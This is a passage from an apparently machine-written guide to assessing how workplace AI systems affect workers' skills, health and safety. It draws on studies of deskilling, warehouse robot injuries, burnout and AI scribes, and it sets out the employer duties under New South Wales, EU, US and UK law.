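The less experienced Norwegian doctors did clearly better with AI, but after it was removed, their rate was not significantly different from the starting level. The trial therefore couldn't show that the AI had taught them anything. Some of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest gain.

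In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

The colonoscopy trainees still did the whole examination while software flagged things they might have missed, whereas the surgical trainees had lost the task itself. That difference probably matters more than how advanced the technology is, because a novice can learn from a prompt while doing the work but learns much less from seeing someone else's finished result. The Duke nurses gained a role in which they read records, formed a view and discussed it with doctors, while the French inspectors lost part of theirs. No study has compared these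 conditions directly, so employers should treat this explanation as a good guess and test it.

At the sling depots, a new inspector could examine twenty slings a week beside an experienced colleague with the screen off. The new inspector would record a finding for each sling, and the two would then compare it with the colleague's opinion and the system's label. The new inspector would get practice and feedback, the experienced one would keep working without the label, and the depot would have a regular record of how well both do without the system. At five minutes per sling, the session would take an hour and forty minutes, which the manager would have to schedule for both of them.

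## Effects on health and safety

A worker can lose contact with coworkers, status or chances to practice skills because of an AI system without being injured or becoming ill. Software has no physical contact with workers, so to show that a system affects health, an assessor has to trace how its use leads to changes in, for example, their backs, lungs or sleep.

The second depot has at least three such routes: a load that falls because of a wrong "fit" label, rapidly repeated hand movements at the bench, and stress from the hourly score. Each needs its own check. Strain from repetition depends on the total number of movements, and inspecting the depot's 1,000 slings at forty seconds each takes only about eleven hours a month. The inspector's hands are probably safe unless other tasks use the same movements, but worry about the score may last all month.

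### How software reaches the body

In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) gives safety practitioners a way to sort these routes. Software has no physical substance, so it can't directly create what Sadowski calls "tangible" hazards (physical, chemical or biological ones). It can make an existing hazard more or less dangerous through the machines, substances and people it controls. But it can create psychosocial hazards directly, by changing how people organise their work, what skills they need and how they get on with each other.

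Sadowski applies this to three systems in an imagined chemical factory. One is a self-driving forklift that uses cameras to avoid people. Any forklift can crush someone, and researchers have studied collisions with conventionally programmed robots for decades. Software trained on examples changes when collisions are likely but doesn't add a new kind of collision. The factory may therefore need different risk controls.

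The second system runs the ventilation, using chemical sensors and cameras that detect who is in each room. It can increase or reduce the amount of fumes that people breathe, even though it contains no dangerous chemicals itself. The third is a chatbot that sends workers their tasks by phone. Although it has no moving parts, a bad instruction can send someone to the wrong valve.

All three can also cause stress, for instance when they behave in ways nobody can explain or film workers who haven't been told how managers will use the footage. Fear of the forklift is a psychosocial hazard even if the forklift never hits anyone.

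In a hazard-side assessment of such systems, the assessor measures the hazard with familiar methods and needs no knowledge of AI. In a system-side assessment, the assessor examines which features of the software could make the hazard worse. Sadowski applies system-side assessment to the ventilation, and the other two entries in this table take the same approach.

| System | Hazard-side assessment | System-side question |
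|---|---|---|
| Self-driving forklift | Read incident reports and workers' compensation claims | Did the developer train it on floors, lighting and clothing like those here? |
| Ventilation | Measure the air and compare it with a room on a conventional system | Does it work in this climate, and do the cameras recognise everyone? |
| Task-assigning chatbot | Watch the work, talk to workers and survey them | Does it know who has the training for a task and who is due a break? |

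Air tests and questions about the software's training data can each reveal problems that the other misses. Suppose a factory in humid Florida uses ventilation software trained on data from dry California. An air test on a dry day might find nothing wrong, while a question about the training data would reveal the problem before the humid season. But the assessor can't find out how much solvent is in the air by asking such questions.

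Sadowski also reminds assessors that they can eliminate the algorithm. If the cameras are there to shut off a machine when someone enters a restricted area, a laser curtain or a switch on the door may be safer.

The framework came from an informal literature review and conversations with practitioners, and Sadowski presents it as a starting point. Its dividing line is hard to apply to repetitive work. Reaching for a shelf once is harmless, but doing it 400 times an hour for a whole shift is not, and software may set that pace. Strictly speaking, the software has altered the risk of an existing movement, but nobody would have listed that movement as a hazard before. An assessor who classifies task-assigning software as a "stress" risk could overlook the shoulder pain.

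### Demands and control

The best-known explanation of how work causes stress is the demand-control model, which the American sociologist Robert Karasek published in 1979. Demands are the amount, pace and difficulty of the work. Control includes both workers' say over how they do their jobs and their chance to use and develop skills. The model divides jobs into four types based on their levels of demands and control.

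| | High control | Low control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | "Active": a developer with a hard deadline who chooses how to meet it | "High strain": a picker who must keep up with robots at a fixed station |
| Low demands | "Low strain": a repairer who works steadily and plans the day | "Passive": an operator who watches a screen where little happens |

Karasek argued that job demands arouse energy for action, which becomes strain when workers can't choose how to use it. His model predicts the most harm where an AI system raises demands and lowers control. The second depot did both by cutting the time per sling and requiring a signature to overrule the label. A system that takes over tedious work and leaves people free to organise the rest should reduce strain.

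Researchers still disagree about whether control over one's work reduces the harm from high demands or only has a separate benefit. This matters to a manager who would rather give inspectors more authority than more time. Letting them scrap any sling would help them either way, but it would make the forty-second pace less harmful only if control reduces the harm from demands.

Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, lists examples of hazards from AI and digital technology in 13 groups. Many of these hazards fit the model or a later version of it, which added support from supervisors and colleagues.

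| Part of the model | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Demands too high | Software sets a pace that leaves too little time; automation removes the routine tasks and leaves only the complex ones |
| Demands too low | Automation removes the complex tasks; more of the job consists of reviewing a system's output |
| Control too low | A computer sets the pace; workers can't adjust the process; software checks whether they keep to their breaks |
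| Support too low | Workers have less access to supervisors, too little training or fewer contacts with colleagues |
| Outside the model | Repetitive or sedentary work; a robot that moves unexpectedly; unfair automated decisions; abuse from customers; work that interrupts sleep |

Too little mental demand at work is easy to miss because it can look like comfort. Automation can make a job more or less mentally demanding, depending on whether it takes over the dull tasks or the interesting ones. A night operator who only confirms a system's decisions would truthfully report not being overworked, so it would be more revealing to ask how long the operator can go without having to think.

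### Warehouse robots and injuries

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The data covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were 40 per cent lower at the warehouses with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77 per cent higher.

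George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) classifies injuries that made people miss work, such as broken bones, as "severe", and sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties, as "non-severe". A worker with a permanently painful wrist could therefore count as a non-severe case.

The robots took over much of the heavy lifting and walking. Amazon also says that its robots reduce walking, bending and twisting. But the people who remained did less varied work at a faster pace, and Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the pace. The rise was especially large during Prime Day and the winter holidays, which supports their explanation. In online posts the researchers analysed, workers described the robotic sites as less exhausting, but some reported having to pick items two or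 three times as fast. Some also said they "zone out", so a job can be too physically demanding while requiring too little thought.

Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on the initial ratio of severe to non-severe injuries. If a warehouse starts with 2 severe and 6 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, applying the two percentages gives 1.2 severe and 10.6 non-severe, so the total rises by almost half. If it starts with 6 severe and 2 non-severe, the total falls by 11 per cent.

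This may help explain why journalists reached a bleaker conclusion. Engadget reports that Reveal, an investigative news publication, found a rate of serious injuries 50 per cent higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Both findings could be right if Reveal counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious. The warehouses may also have differed in size, age or workload, which a simple comparison of rates does not adjust for.

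The robots in this study were not necessarily AI systems, and Amazon's software probably mattered as much as its machines. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how the company's warehouses set productivity targets and use data from handheld devices to check whether workers meet them. An employer with the same robots but lower targets might see severe injuries fall without as large a rise in other injuries, although the study didn't test this.

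### Stress, burnout and wellbeing

The association between AI and workers' mental health varies with what the AI does. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, 20 of which measured burnout or one of its established components, such as emotional exhaustion. Systems that assisted workers were generally associated with less burnout, while systems that monitored or directed them were associated with more.

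Much of the positive evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. In one trial, researchers gave 66 US practitioners a scribe at randomly assigned times. Scores for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). In a study of 263 clinicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after they began using a scribe, but there was no comparison group. In another study, of 57 clinicians, the share fell from 42.1 to 35.1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

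Fang and colleagues call three randomised trials the strongest evidence for assistive AI, but only the first compared using a work tool with working without it. The second gave nurses in South Korea an AI-tailored intervention, apparently to treat their burnout rather than to help with their tasks. The third compared two brands of AI scribe. Burnout fell with both, but this is only a before-and-after result, because no group worked without a scribe.

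The evidence that monitoring harms workers comes from weaker study designs. A survey of 953 Chinese delivery riders found more burnout among those who reported more algorithmic management, and a survey of 27,252 European workers linked AI monitoring and task allocation to time pressure and less autonomy. Both surveys questioned workers only once, so they cannot show that monitoring caused these problems. Exhausted riders may notice the algorithm more, and the firms that monitor most closely may also pay the least. The demand-control model predicts the contrast between scribes and monitoring, but the contrast may also reflect differences between hospital clinicians and couriers.

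Several studies found no clear harm. In a survey of 197 Australian workers, generative AI use was not significantly associated with burnout. A series of surveys with roughly 20,000 people each found no link between exposure to AI or robots and higher stress. Among 6,726 Chinese radiologists, however, the odds of burnout were 20 per cent higher for those who used AI.

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) has the advantage of following people over time. It uses German survey data from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The study found no significant harm to wellbeing or mental health from occupational exposure, and some improvement in physical health, possibly because jobs became less physically demanding. When it used workers' own reports of AI exposure instead, it found small negative effects on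 life and job satisfaction. The data end before generative AI became common, and German workers have unusually strong representation, so the results may not hold today or in other countries.

An earlier Chinese study, *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), also found a benefit. It linked the adoption of industrial AI in cities to better mental health among workers, partly through changes in work intensity and wages. City-level figures can't show whether the people who felt better were the ones working with AI.

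Two 2026 studies of broad groups of workers found opposite associations between AI and wellbeing. In the United States, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that people who used AI for more of their tasks were slightly more satisfied with life. After adjustment for occupation, remote work and other differences, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher, about the difference between the 50th and 54th percentiles. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which used data on more than 8,000 employees in the EU, found a weak negative association between AI exposure and wellbeing.

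The difference may arise because the US study counted tasks for which people used AI, while the European measure included software that allocates work and tracks workers. The European data did not support the researchers' theory that AI exposure reduces wellbeing by making people feel threatened.

Workers also report fatigue from using AI. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,488 US workers who used AI, in which 14 per cent reported symptoms such as headaches, "brain fog" and slower decisions. Many office workers have headaches without AI, so the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. It is still a reason to ask people who review AI output all day how they feel afterwards.

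### AI that is meant to protect workers

Employers also buy AI to prevent injuries. *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Risks in Occupational Safety and Health* (Baraza and Torrent-Sellens, 2026) mentions robots that work at height or handle toxic substances, and cameras that detect awkward postures. Sending a robot into a tank of toxic gas keeps a worker out of danger. It is less clear that a posture alert prevents back pain, since the worker may have no other way to reach the load and may resent the camera.

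Few studies have measured how occupational health and safety tools that use AI affect injury, illness or death. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched for such studies and found that two of 1,255 articles qualified, one of which was of low quality.

A Japanese trial tested a chatbot with 94 engineers and clerical workers. For 12 weeks, the chatbot sent one group daily exercises that took up to a minute, along with advice on posture and mindfulness. The control group had the company's usual three-minute exercise break. The share with severe neck, shoulder or back symptoms fell from 77 to 33 per cent in the chatbot group and from 76 to 67 per cent in the control group. The difference is large, but participants rated their own pain and presumably knew whether they had the chatbot. The trial also provides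 little evidence about workers whose pain comes from lifting.

Schulte and colleagues found a similar gap in research on protecting workers from AI. Their review covered 216 sources and 14 categories of potential hazard. Fewer than half of the sources proposed any risk control, and hardly anyone had tested one. An employer that adopts a recommended measure will therefore usually have little evidence that it works, so it would be useful to record the results.

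### Why it is hard to identify the cause

Employers usually make other changes when they introduce an AI system. The second depot bought software, cut the time allowed per sling and introduced an hourly score. If inspectors then start sleeping badly, a before-and-after comparison can't show which change caused it. Removing the software might not help if the shorter time limit stays.

Managers also choose who gets the new tools. If they start with keen, healthy volunteers, the system will seem to improve health, whereas a lifting robot given to people who already have bad backs will seem harmful. Workers who can't stand the pace may also leave, and those who remain will look healthier than the original group.

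Poor health can come before the use of AI. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 Chinese employees twice, a month apart. Those who used AI more in the first survey tended to have more burnout in the second, after accounting for their initial burnout. Those with more burnout in the first survey also tended to use AI more in the second, perhaps because it saved effort, though this reverse link faded in a further check. The reverse link is still plausible enough that a single survey showing burnt-out people using a lot of AI can't establish which came first.

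Injury records are incomplete because people don't report every injury. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites an estimate of how many non-fatal injuries US government figures miss, and a study of union carpenters subtitled "You're pretty much screwed if you get hurt at work". SOC (2024), a coalition of American unions, says a government investigation in Missouri found many injured Amazon workers who had visited the on-site clinic 20 or more times without a referral to outside care. The coalition campaigns against Amazon's safety record, but its example shows how an injury can stay out of the records even when the worker asks for help.

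An AI system can change how many injuries are reported as well as how many occur. If stopping to report a sore wrist lowers a worker's hourly score, fewer workers will report one, and the recorded injury rate will fall even if just as many are hurt. Cameras may raise the recorded rate by capturing incidents that nobody used to report.

Differences in reporting can also distort comparisons between countries. Schulte and colleagues cite a strong correlation (0.72, where 1 would be perfect) between the share of businesses using AI in each EU country and its rate of workplace accidents in 2021. But countries with more AI may be better at recording accidents. The figures don't show whether the accidents happened in the businesses that used AI.

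An employer with several sites can avoid some of these problems by copying the trial of AI scribes. It could randomly choose the order in which sites get the system, take the same measurements everywhere, and compare sites that have it with those still waiting. To separate the effect of the software from the effect of a new target, it would have to keep the old target until all the sites had been using the software for a few months.

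### Tracking health before and after

Health figures from before and after the purchase should ideally come from the same season, because a warehouse in December is not comparable with one in March. Most employers can take these measures.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | All of them, including first aid and lighter duties, with lost-time injuries shown separately | People may stop reporting once the system scores them |
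| Pain | A short, regular survey of neck, back, shoulders and hands | Workers with the worst pain may have left |
| Near misses | Dropped loads, emergency stops, damaged equipment found late | New sensors may detect more of them |
| Demands, control and exhaustion | The same established questionnaire each time | Workers won't be frank if managers can identify them |
| Absence, transfers and resignations | Monthly figures by team and shift | Pay or the local job market may be the cause |
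| Hours | Overtime, missed breaks and messages outside working hours | Unpaid work may not appear in the records |
| Air, noise or vibration | Standard measurements at busy and quiet times | A good result may not last into another season |

Counting only lost-time injuries would have made Amazon's robots look like an unqualified success. The result also depends on whether injuries are divided by output or by hours worked. Suppose 100 warehouse workers handle a million parcels a year and have 8 injuries, and that with robots the same workers handle three million and have 12. Injuries per parcel have halved, but each worker is 50 per cent more likely to get hurt. Safety practitioners should use injuries per hour worked, because the aim is to protect workers.

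In small workplaces, surveys of pain and exhaustion are more useful than injury counts. A depot that averages two injuries a year has about a 14 per cent chance of a year with none, even if nothing has changed. A manager who installs an AI system just before such a year will be tempted to credit the system. Pain and exhaustion are common enough to show a change sooner, but where there are only five or six inspectors, the assessor may learn more by talking to each of them.

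The depot should repeat the measurements after any software update or change to targets or staffing. Safe Work Australia mentions updates as changes that can bring new risks. For example, an update that makes the system reject more slings could double the storekeeper's lifting even though nobody at the depot decided to change the job.

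## What the law requires employers to assess

In most countries, employers have a general duty to find out whether work is harming people and to address any harm, though few laws mention pain surveys or counts of near misses. This duty covers any equipment or working method, so it applies to AI systems even if the law predates them. Some legislatures have also created duties specific to AI, which apply only if the technology meets a legal definition or performs a listed task.

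At the second depot, the software's label, the inspector's hourly score and the forty-second allowance can all contribute to an accident. A general duty covers all three, while a duty written for AI may cover only one or two of them, or none. However, a duty written for AI can specify risks that an employer might otherwise overlook.

### New South Wales

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has legislated both kinds of duty. Section 19 of its Work Health and Safety Act 2011 requires a business to ensure the health and safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The business must weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, what it knows or should know about the hazard, and whether suitable remedies exist. It considers cost last, and cost is an excuse only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Dropping the signature rule would cost the second depot almost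 nothing, so it would struggle to defend keeping the rule.

In February 2026, NSW added duties covering "digital work systems". NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) records that the bill passed on 12 February and received assent on 18 February. A digital work system is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". An earlier draft also listed "software", but Parliament removed it over concerns that it could cover email, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still much wider than AI because it covers any algorithm, including a formula that turns a count of slings into an hourly score.

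The Act adds a sentence to section 19 requiring a business to ensure that its use of digital work systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. It also creates section 21A, under which a business must ensure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by such systems doesn't put a worker at risk. The business must also consider whether this allocation creates any of four risks (NSW Parliament, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, 2026). The examples below are invented.

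| Risk to consider | Example at a sling depot |
|---|---|
| Excessive or unreasonable workloads | Software sends a sling to the bench every forty seconds, though an adequate check takes two minutes |
| Excessive or unreasonable metrics to assess and track performance | The hourly score falls while the inspector looks for a supervisor |
| Excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance | The camera that photographs slings also records each time the inspector leaves the bench |
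| Unlawful discrimination | Rota software gives older inspectors fewer shifts |

Section 21A requires a business only to "consider" the workload, so a business that did so and changed nothing would have complied with that part of the section. It could still breach the duty to keep workers safe.

The section also applies only when a digital system allocates work. A "fit" label doesn't allocate work to the inspector, so a wrong label would probably come under the new sentence in section 19 instead. If the manager set the forty seconds and wrote them on a whiteboard, only the older duty applies, because no digital system allocated the work. An assessor who assessed only the four risks could therefore miss the worst problem at the bench.

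The Act doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable". Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) suggests that the terms may cover automated schedules that ignore fatigue or breaks, and targets that push workers to put output before safety. Mallesons expects existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue to give employers some help. A measured ratio of time needed to time allowed would also be useful evidence, since a business would find it hard to call a workload reasonable if the work needs three times as long as workers are given.

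### Whether the new duties have started

The new duties are not yet in force. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the only provisions that have commenced let the regulator prepare guidelines on union inspections.

The regulator and some lawyers differ on when the remaining provisions can start. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says they will all start on a date the government announces, at least one month after the guidelines appear. Holding Redlich says that only the inspection power has to wait for the guidelines, so the government could bring in the employers' duties at any time. Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws* also applies the one-month delay only to the inspection power. An employer who waits for the guidelines before assessing its systems therefore risks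 starting after the new duties apply, and in any case section 19 already applies to the same systems.

### What union officials can inspect

In New South Wales, union officials with a safety entry permit can enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach of safety law. They can inspect any work system relevant to the suspected breach, including a digital one. Greenwood's *Recent Changes Made to the Rights of WHS Entry Permit Holders* explains that since 13 October 2025 permit holders have also been able to take measurements, photographs and videos.

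The new power lets an official require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system. An official who is locked out of the system can't learn much, but with assistance might see how the software calculates the hourly score. The second depot would have trouble explaining the threshold for a "fit" label, since its manager doesn't know who set the threshold.

The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow the regulator's guidelines. A business must help unless doing so would break another law. Mallesons puts the maximum fine for refusing at A$66,770 for a company and A$13,310 for an individual. Either side can ask a SafeWork inspector to help with a dispute, and the state's Industrial Relations Commission can decide it.

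This power drew more criticism than the duties did. Business groups fear that officials will access emails, payroll records and personal information, and the opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* replies that the power is tied to a suspected safety breach and doesn't give unions unrestricted access to a company's technology. The scope of the power will depend largely on how the guidelines define "reasonable assistance" and "relevant".

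### Did the older duty already cover all this?

The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, which represents safety practitioners, called the bill "fundamentally flawed". In the institute's *Calls for NSW Government to Rethink New Digital Safety Laws for Workplaces* (2026), chair Celia Antonovsky argues that an impossible target tires a driver just as much "whether that target was set by a manager or an algorithm". On this view, the hazard is bad work design, and a law that treats technology as a separate hazard will distract people from it. Such a law also makes New South Wales differ from the national model.

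Mallesons also argues that section 19 was already broad enough to cover new technology, so a specific duty was unnecessary. Supporters of the Act hardly dispute that section 19 was this broad. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* accepts that section 19 has always required businesses to keep workers safe, and says that section 21A makes clear that this duty covers digital systems. The state treasurer told Parliament that the bill would put the matter "beyond doubt". The NSW Government says that the reforms both clarify existing duties and add to them. It also says that they respond to a parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2022 after seven public hearings and a visit to an Amazon warehouse.

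The critics have the better argument about the scope of the duty, because it is hard to think of a harm under section 21A that section 19 would have permitted. But employers can still fail to assess a risk that the duty covers. Many managers think of rota software as an office tool, and a statute that names workloads, metrics and surveillance gives safety representatives a specific provision to cite. Antonovsky's worry about distraction is also reasonable, and employers can address it by asking about all four risks no matter who or what allocates the work.

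### Duties of employers and designers across Australia

Safe Work Australia, which drafts model laws for the states and territories but doesn't enforce them, says existing duties apply to AI. It says a business must identify how a technology could affect physical and psychological health, and must consult workers and their representatives before introducing it. Businesses that share a duty, such as an agency and the depot where its staff work, must also consult each other. Workers need training, information about how the business will use the technology, and real opportunities to raise concerns.

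Designers also have duties. They must define the product's purpose and limits, identify hazards, control the risks, and pass on what a business needs to know. The sling system's vendor would have to tell the depot that the software misses one damaged sling in 20. A vendor might contest this, because the model Act's duty on designers covers "plant", substances and structures. Software sold without equipment does not clearly fit any of these categories. A depot can avoid that argument by putting the same requirements in the contract.

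The national model laws may change. *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, a statement from the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), welcomes a review of those laws that was released on 19 October 2026. The review calls for a national AI strategy that addresses surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. If the model laws come to cover the same matters as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review the Act against them.

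### Four European laws and one sling depot

In the European Union, the general duty comes from the Framework Directive of 1989. A directive binds governments, which write it into national law. This one makes employers responsible for safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". They must evaluate the risks, including those from their choice of equipment, and deal with them at source. They must adapt the work to the individual, in particular to relieve monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate", like that at the second depot. They must also consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect safety and health. A worker who leaves a place of serious and immediate danger must not be put at a disadvantage for doing so.

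The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit workers, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. An employer using a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in that decision.

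The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out risk management, but it doesn't require most private employers to do their own risk assessment. That duty still comes from the Framework Directive. The Act requires employers only to inform workers, whereas the directive requires employers to consult them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when software processes information about people. An employer must assess the impact in advance if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as systematic monitoring of staff often does. The GDPR also restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

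A decision can still fall under these rules when a human is involved. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. It bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also assess how their automated systems affect accidents, stress and physical strain, and must not use them to put workers under undue pressure. These safety rules protect only platform workers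 with an employment relationship, so they don't cover self-employed couriers, who still have the right to a review.

If the second depot were in Europe, these laws would apply to it very unevenly. The "fit" label could lead to someone's death, but software that inspects slings is probably not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Scoring workers is on the list, but a score from a simple formula may not count as AI. The GDPR covers the score because it is about a person, but does little to address whether the sling is safe. The rules on platform work wouldn't apply because the inspectors don't work through a platform. Only the Framework Directive clearly covers the label, the score and the forty seconds together.

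### When the European rules apply

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. The ban on AI that infers workers' emotions was already in force, and the postponement didn't affect it.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Framework Directive | In national law since the end of 1992 |
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
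| Platform Work Directive | Governments had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems for recruiting and managing workers | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products, such as safety components | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

An employer that scores its staff with AI must assess the scores now rather than wait until December 2027, because the Framework Directive and the GDPR already apply. Governments often transpose directives late, so anyone assessing a platform should check the national law.

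### Why complying with the AI Act isn't enough

*Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, an April 2026 discussion paper from the EU's safety agency, EU-OSHA, stresses that the AI Act complements other European and national laws, so an employer can comply with the Act and still be using a system unlawfully. For example, an employer that buys a properly certified performance monitor, trains an overseer and informs the staff could still break safety law by setting a pace that injures people, or data protection law by collecting more data than it needs.

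The paper is mainly about AI meant to protect workers, such as wearable sensors. *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety*, The Hague University of Applied Sciences' summary of its researchers' findings, describes the line between a permitted safety tool and prohibited surveillance as often "razor-thin".

The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that detects drowsy drivers. If the supplier adds a feature that infers whether drivers are angry or unhappy, the ban covers that feature unless the exception applies. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly and says that it doesn't allow general monitoring of stress at work. An employer could therefore break the law by using AI that infers emotions to measure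 a psychosocial hazard. An anonymous questionnaire would carry much less legal risk.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal safety standard for AI at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. That wording clearly covers a damaged sling, but it would be much harder to apply to stress from an hourly score.

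Some states go further. California requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and bans quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. From 1 January 2027, its privacy rules will also require many businesses to notify people before using technology that replaces human judgement in significant employment decisions. Those rules count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline. It also bans uses that discriminate.

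The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on older legal duties. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and 1999 regulations require a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. Employers must consult union safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. British rules on lifting equipment normally require a competent person to examine slings thoroughly at least every six months, but don't specify how long the examination should take.

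Since February 2026, British data protection law has permitted more decisions without meaningful human involvement, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Employers must still tell people about significant automated decisions and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### Time to review, and the other gaps

None of these laws sets a minimum time for checking an AI system's output. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention time, though a court could decide that "support" includes it. The Platform Work Directive comes closer by requiring enough staff for effective oversight. The Framework Directive guarantees adequate time to workers the employer designates to handle safety, but not to an inspector checking labels. An employer could therefore appoint a trained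 overseer with full authority, give that person forty seconds per decision, and appear to comply with the AI Act.

The general duties are the best way to close this gap. If the schedule allows too little time for an adequate check, the lack of time is itself a hazard that the employer must assess like any other. The table lists what the main laws require on each question of the assessment, including some not yet in force.

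| Question of the assessment | Legal source | What it demands | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system, and who else does it affect? | Framework Directive; Australian safety laws; AI Act | Consulting workers on new technology; informing them before using high-risk AI | A list of roles; any check that the actual users match the intended ones |
| How much does the machine decide? | GDPR; UK data protection law | Safeguards for significant automated decisions about people | Decisions about things, such as whether a sling is safe |
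| Is there time to review the output? | Section 21A in New South Wales; Framework Directive; AI Act | Considering excessive workloads; reducing the effects of machine-paced work; supporting overseers | Any minimum time for a check |
| Can workers challenge the output? | GDPR; Platform Work Directive; AI Act | Human review or an explanation of certain decisions about the worker | An operator's power to overrule a label without a penalty |
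| Who answers for the outcome? | General safety duties | The employer remains responsible for safety | Which manager must have the information, time and authority to prevent harm |
| What are the effects on health, skills and relationships? | Framework Directive; section 19 in New South Wales; British safety law | Assessing and controlling risks to physical and mental health | Loss of skill or contact with colleagues, unless it creates a health or safety risk |

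## Methods for carrying out the assessment

The law leaves employers largely free to choose how they assess an AI system. Most can start from an ordinary risk assessment, but the assessor should spend longer observing the job and return when the software or the work changes.

1. Fix the scope. Name the system, the decisions it influences and the people it affects. At the second depot, the scope runs from the inspection bench to the lift and includes the hourly score.
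2. Observe and interview. Watch a quiet hour, a busy hour and a night shift, and ask people what they do when they disagree with the screen.
3. Map tasks and decisions. Draw what people actually do, mark each point where a person or the software decides something, and have the workers correct the drawing.
4. Look for ways the work can fail, including when the software performs exactly as the vendor promised. It helps to follow Sadowski in both measuring the hazard and questioning the software.
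5. Judge the risks by their likelihood and severity.
6. Choose risk controls, starting from the top of the hierarchy.
7. Test the controls on one bench or one shift before relying on them.
8. Review the assessment after each change.

Anact (2025), France's agency for improving working conditions, suggests interview topics such as work organisation, team cohesion, exposure to risks and the meaning people find in their jobs.

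Assessments often become vague at step 5. Many employers rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, which gives a rare death and a daily nuisance the same score of 5. Words such as "possible" also mean different things to different people. An estimate such as "almost eleven damaged slings a year reach a crane, and one could kill somebody" is better, because a colleague can check the number and dispute it. Stress has no such count, so the assessor can record how many people are exposed to its source and for how many hours a week.

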